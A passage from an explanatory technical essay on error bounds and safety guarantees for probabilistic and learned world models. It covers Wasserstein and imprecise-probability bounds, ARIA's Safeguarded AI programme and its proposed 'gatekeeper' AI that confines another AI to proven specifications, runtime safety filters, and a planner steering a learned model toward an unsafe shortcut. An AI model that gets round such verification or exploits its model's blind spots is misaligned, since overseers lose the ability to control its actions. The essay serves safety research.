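Suppose a tank overflows at 3 m, and the model's level is normally distributed with mean 2.5 m and standard deviation 0.1 m. The model puts the probability of overflow at 2.9 × 10^(−7). If W is 1 mm, the bound depends on the margin as follows:

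| Margin δ | Model's probability of coming within δ | W/δ | Bound on overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.000003 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 10 cm | 0.00003 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 18 cm | 0.0007 | 0.0056 | 0.0062 |
| 30 cm | 0.0228 | 0.0033 | 0.0261 |

The best margin is about 18 cm, but the resulting bound of 0.0062 is still more than 20,000 times the probability computed from the model. Certifying a bound of one in a million would require W to be below about six nanometres, whatever the margin.

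The bound is weak because W is an average, which can be small even when a rare error is large. Distances that penalise long moves more heavily give better bounds. With the p-Wasserstein distance W_p, the last term becomes (W_p/δ)^p. If W_4 is 1 mm, a margin of 3 cm gives a bound of about 2.5 × 10^(−6). If some coupling never moves the level by more than 3 cm, the last term disappears and the bound is 1.3 × 10^(−6). Approximate simulation relations provide this kind of guarantee.

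These figures apply to a single moment. To bound the probability that the tank overflows at any time during a run, the modeller needs a distance between whole histories, such as the largest difference in level at any step.

No choice of distance can give a safety guarantee if the outcomes it compares leave out the hazard. Wang and colleagues point out that some world models predict only what a task needs, and that two histories can look the same for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. For example, a model that tracks deliveries but not bystanders could have zero error on everything it represents and still miss a danger to a bystander.

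### Sets of distributions

A modeller can give each component a set of possible maps, instead of one map and a distance, and verify the specification for every choice of maps from these sets. The guarantee holds for the reference if each of its components belongs to the corresponding set. This method needs no separate error term because the verification already covers the worst member of each set.

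The advantage of a set is that it can record the direction of an error. The table below compares three kinds of knowledge about a reference that may differ from P.

| What the modeller knows | Largest two-step failure probability from OK |
|---|---|
| Every column is within 0.01 of P's in total variation | 0.0209 |
| Every entry is at most 1.5 times P's | 0.00225 |
| OK never fails directly, OK degrades with probability at most 0.03, and degraded fails with probability at most 0.06 | 0.0018 |

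The third description gives the exact figure for Q. It still needs evidence that an OK pump can't fail directly, which clean records alone can't provide.

Composing such sets is harder than it seems. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) studies convex sets of distributions, which contain every mixture of their members. These sets combine ordinary chance with Knightian uncertainty, where an unknown has no probability attached. The paper's standard example of Knightian uncertainty is a draw from an urn with an unknown mix of balls.

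The usual way to compose convex sets picks a distribution separately for each intermediate outcome, so an unknown that should be the same across outcomes can take a different value in each. Suppose a valve is either type A or type B, and nobody knows which. Type A sticks with probability 0.02 on cold days and never on hot ones, and type B does the reverse. Half of all days are cold. Whichever type it is, the valve sticks on a random day with probability 0.01. But the usual composition lets the type differ between cold and hot days, so its worst case is type A on cold days and type B on hot ones, which gives a sticking probability of 0.02.

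Liell-Cock and Staton show that this problem arises in any model with unnamed choices that follows two seemingly obvious rules: the order of independent draws doesn't matter, and a draw made before an "if" can move into both branches. In such a model, one shared unknown is equivalent to two separate unknowns.

They solve the problem by naming each unknown. A component then becomes a stochastic map with an extra input for each name, and composition keeps track of which components share a name. They prove that the resulting set of distributions always lies inside the set that the usual method gives, so the bounds are at least as tight. They also prove that adding any more equations to their system would either break composition or equate different sets of distributions.

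A tighter set is sound only if the names match how the choices are actually made. If an operator can change the valve after seeing the weather, the choice depends on the intermediate outcome, and 0.02 is the right worst case.

### What Safeguarded AI asks for

The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on several of these problems. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) covers a workshop held in March of that year. According to the report, the most critical feature to model is "imprecise reachability probabilities", meaning uncertain probabilities of reaching particular states. At the workshop, Staton spoke on compositional imprecise probability, and one group discussed adding named unknowns to a model, the approach that Liell-Cock and Staton published in May.

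The programme's call for theory proposals followed in April. It defines correctness over a class of models: for every model in the class, the probability of harm from deployment must stay within a limit set by society. It asks for languages that can state and verify three relations between models:

- exact simulation;
- sound abstraction, where the coarse model allows every behaviour of the detailed one;
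- approximation within a bounded behavioural distance, "perhaps Hausdorff-Kantorovich distance".

The call also asks that a small change to a component require only a small change to the proof. Additive bounds suit this requirement because an engineer who replaces one component only has to measure its new error and redo the sum. The funded theory projects include Bonchi's on metrics, Zanasi's on axioms for string diagrams of probabilistic processes, and Staton's on categorical probability.

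Much of the programme around this theory has since changed. Dalrymple's earlier thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI system act only within agreed specifications, backed by proofs. ARIA planned to fund a dedicated machine-learning team to build the AI systems this required. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA stopped selecting that team because frontier models were likely to gain many of the required abilities anyway.

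Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports in the 2026 thesis that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and aims instead to improve society's resilience, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a planned second phase of applications to cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical processes.

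Ammann still wants a framework for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and specifications that limit the probability of harm, for example relative to doing nothing. A limit relative to doing nothing is harder to certify than a limit on a single probability, because if the model's predictions with and without the AI system can each be wrong by E, their difference can be wrong by 2E. For two steps of the pump, 2E would be 0.04.

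The change of focus affects which results the programme will test first. Many security properties of software, such as a firewall never passing a forbidden message, are exact, so proving them requires little approximate reasoning. Power grids and medical devices remain possible later applications, and their models will need error bounds.

### Learned models and safety filters

The premise about component errors is hardest to justify for learned world models. Under total variation, these errors need to be bounded only on inputs that the *model* reaches with the chosen policy, because the proof can replace the components in order from the first, so the inputs to each replaced step come from the model. But a planner may steer the model into places with little data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* gives the example of a warehouse robot that finds a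 rarely visited shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the forklifts there never appeared in its training data.

One response is to measure the model's errors while the robot is running. A safety filter overrides a planned action when it predicts danger. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a filter that uses a learned model to predict a compressed description of the robot's situation. At each step, the filter compares the last prediction with the description inferred from the latest camera images. Recent errors determine a radius around the next prediction, and the filter evaluates the planned action by the least safe situation within that radius. If errors exceed the radius too often, the radius grows.

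In one simulation, a car enters a slippery area where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. A competing filter measures uncertainty by the disagreement between several models, but they all make the same mistake, so the disagreement stays low and the car crashes. Cao and Bansal's filter detects the rising prediction error and steers away in time. Cao and Bansal also tested filters on a physical robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were delayed, their filter rescued twice as many runs from failure as the best competing filter.

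Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for their simulated robot arm, this happens in at most 30% of steps in the long run, with probability at least 95%. For a run of 100 steps, the limit is 47%. The theorem assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's interventions can make them differ. It also doesn't restrict when large errors occur, so they could all come as the arm passes a fragile vase. Cao and Bansal state that the method doesn't provide formal safety guarantees.

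*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Chandra, Navneet and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, describing a traffic-signal controller with "end-to-end theoretical guarantees". It uses Lipschitz constants enforced during training to calculate the largest model error the controller can tolerate. This is the right kind of calculation for a composed system, but the paper measures the model's error as an average over held-out data, which doesn't bound the error on each input.

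In experiments, the controller had a safety rate of 95.2%, compared with 69% for a standard learning method. This is a large improvement, but the experiments do not prove that the remaining failures are within a limit.

### A learned bound carried through to the whole task

*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) accounts for errors in learned components in a guarantee for the whole system. A robot has to cross a building with many rooms without hitting moving obstacles. In each room, it learns policies for leaving safely by each exit and a small model of the room. A planner then chooses a route using the estimated probabilities of leaving each room safely.

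Each room's model comes with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, which bounds its error with a stated level of confidence. Delgrange and colleagues use the average error of the room models to bound the gap between the predicted and true values of the whole task.

Several premises hold here because of how the paper sets up the problem. For example, the map of rooms is given, so the wiring is known. The average error in each room depends on where the robot enters, so the paper estimates the entrance probabilities under a random planner. It can then reuse the rooms' guarantees when designing the final planner.

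The guarantees also use discounting, which is safer here than in the earlier reactor example. A success after i steps counts as γ^i, so the task's discounted value can't exceed the true probability of success. If the discounted value is at least 0.9, then the robot reaches its target safely with probability at least 0.9. With a specification that only requires avoiding disaster, discounting late failures would make the system look safer than it is.

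In the case study, a standard deep learning method failed to find a policy that reached the target, even with extra rewards to guide it. The combined controller succeeded with high probability, and its observed performance was close to the prediction. The test used a simulated grid world, so it supports the method but doesn't show that anyone could obtain equally good room models for a real building.

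*Deep SPI* (2025) proves a different kind of guarantee, called safe policy improvement. If a learned model's prediction errors are small and each change to the policy is limited, the new policy will not earn much less reward than the old one. The guarantee does not cover a separate safety specification, so if the old policy was dangerous, the new one may be too.

Both lines of work need reliable error estimates as the policy changes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes current estimators as conservative and often static, because they assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. It proposes updating the estimates as new data arrive and limiting how far ahead the agent plans wherever the local error is large. In the warehouse, the verifier would then mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had enough data about it.
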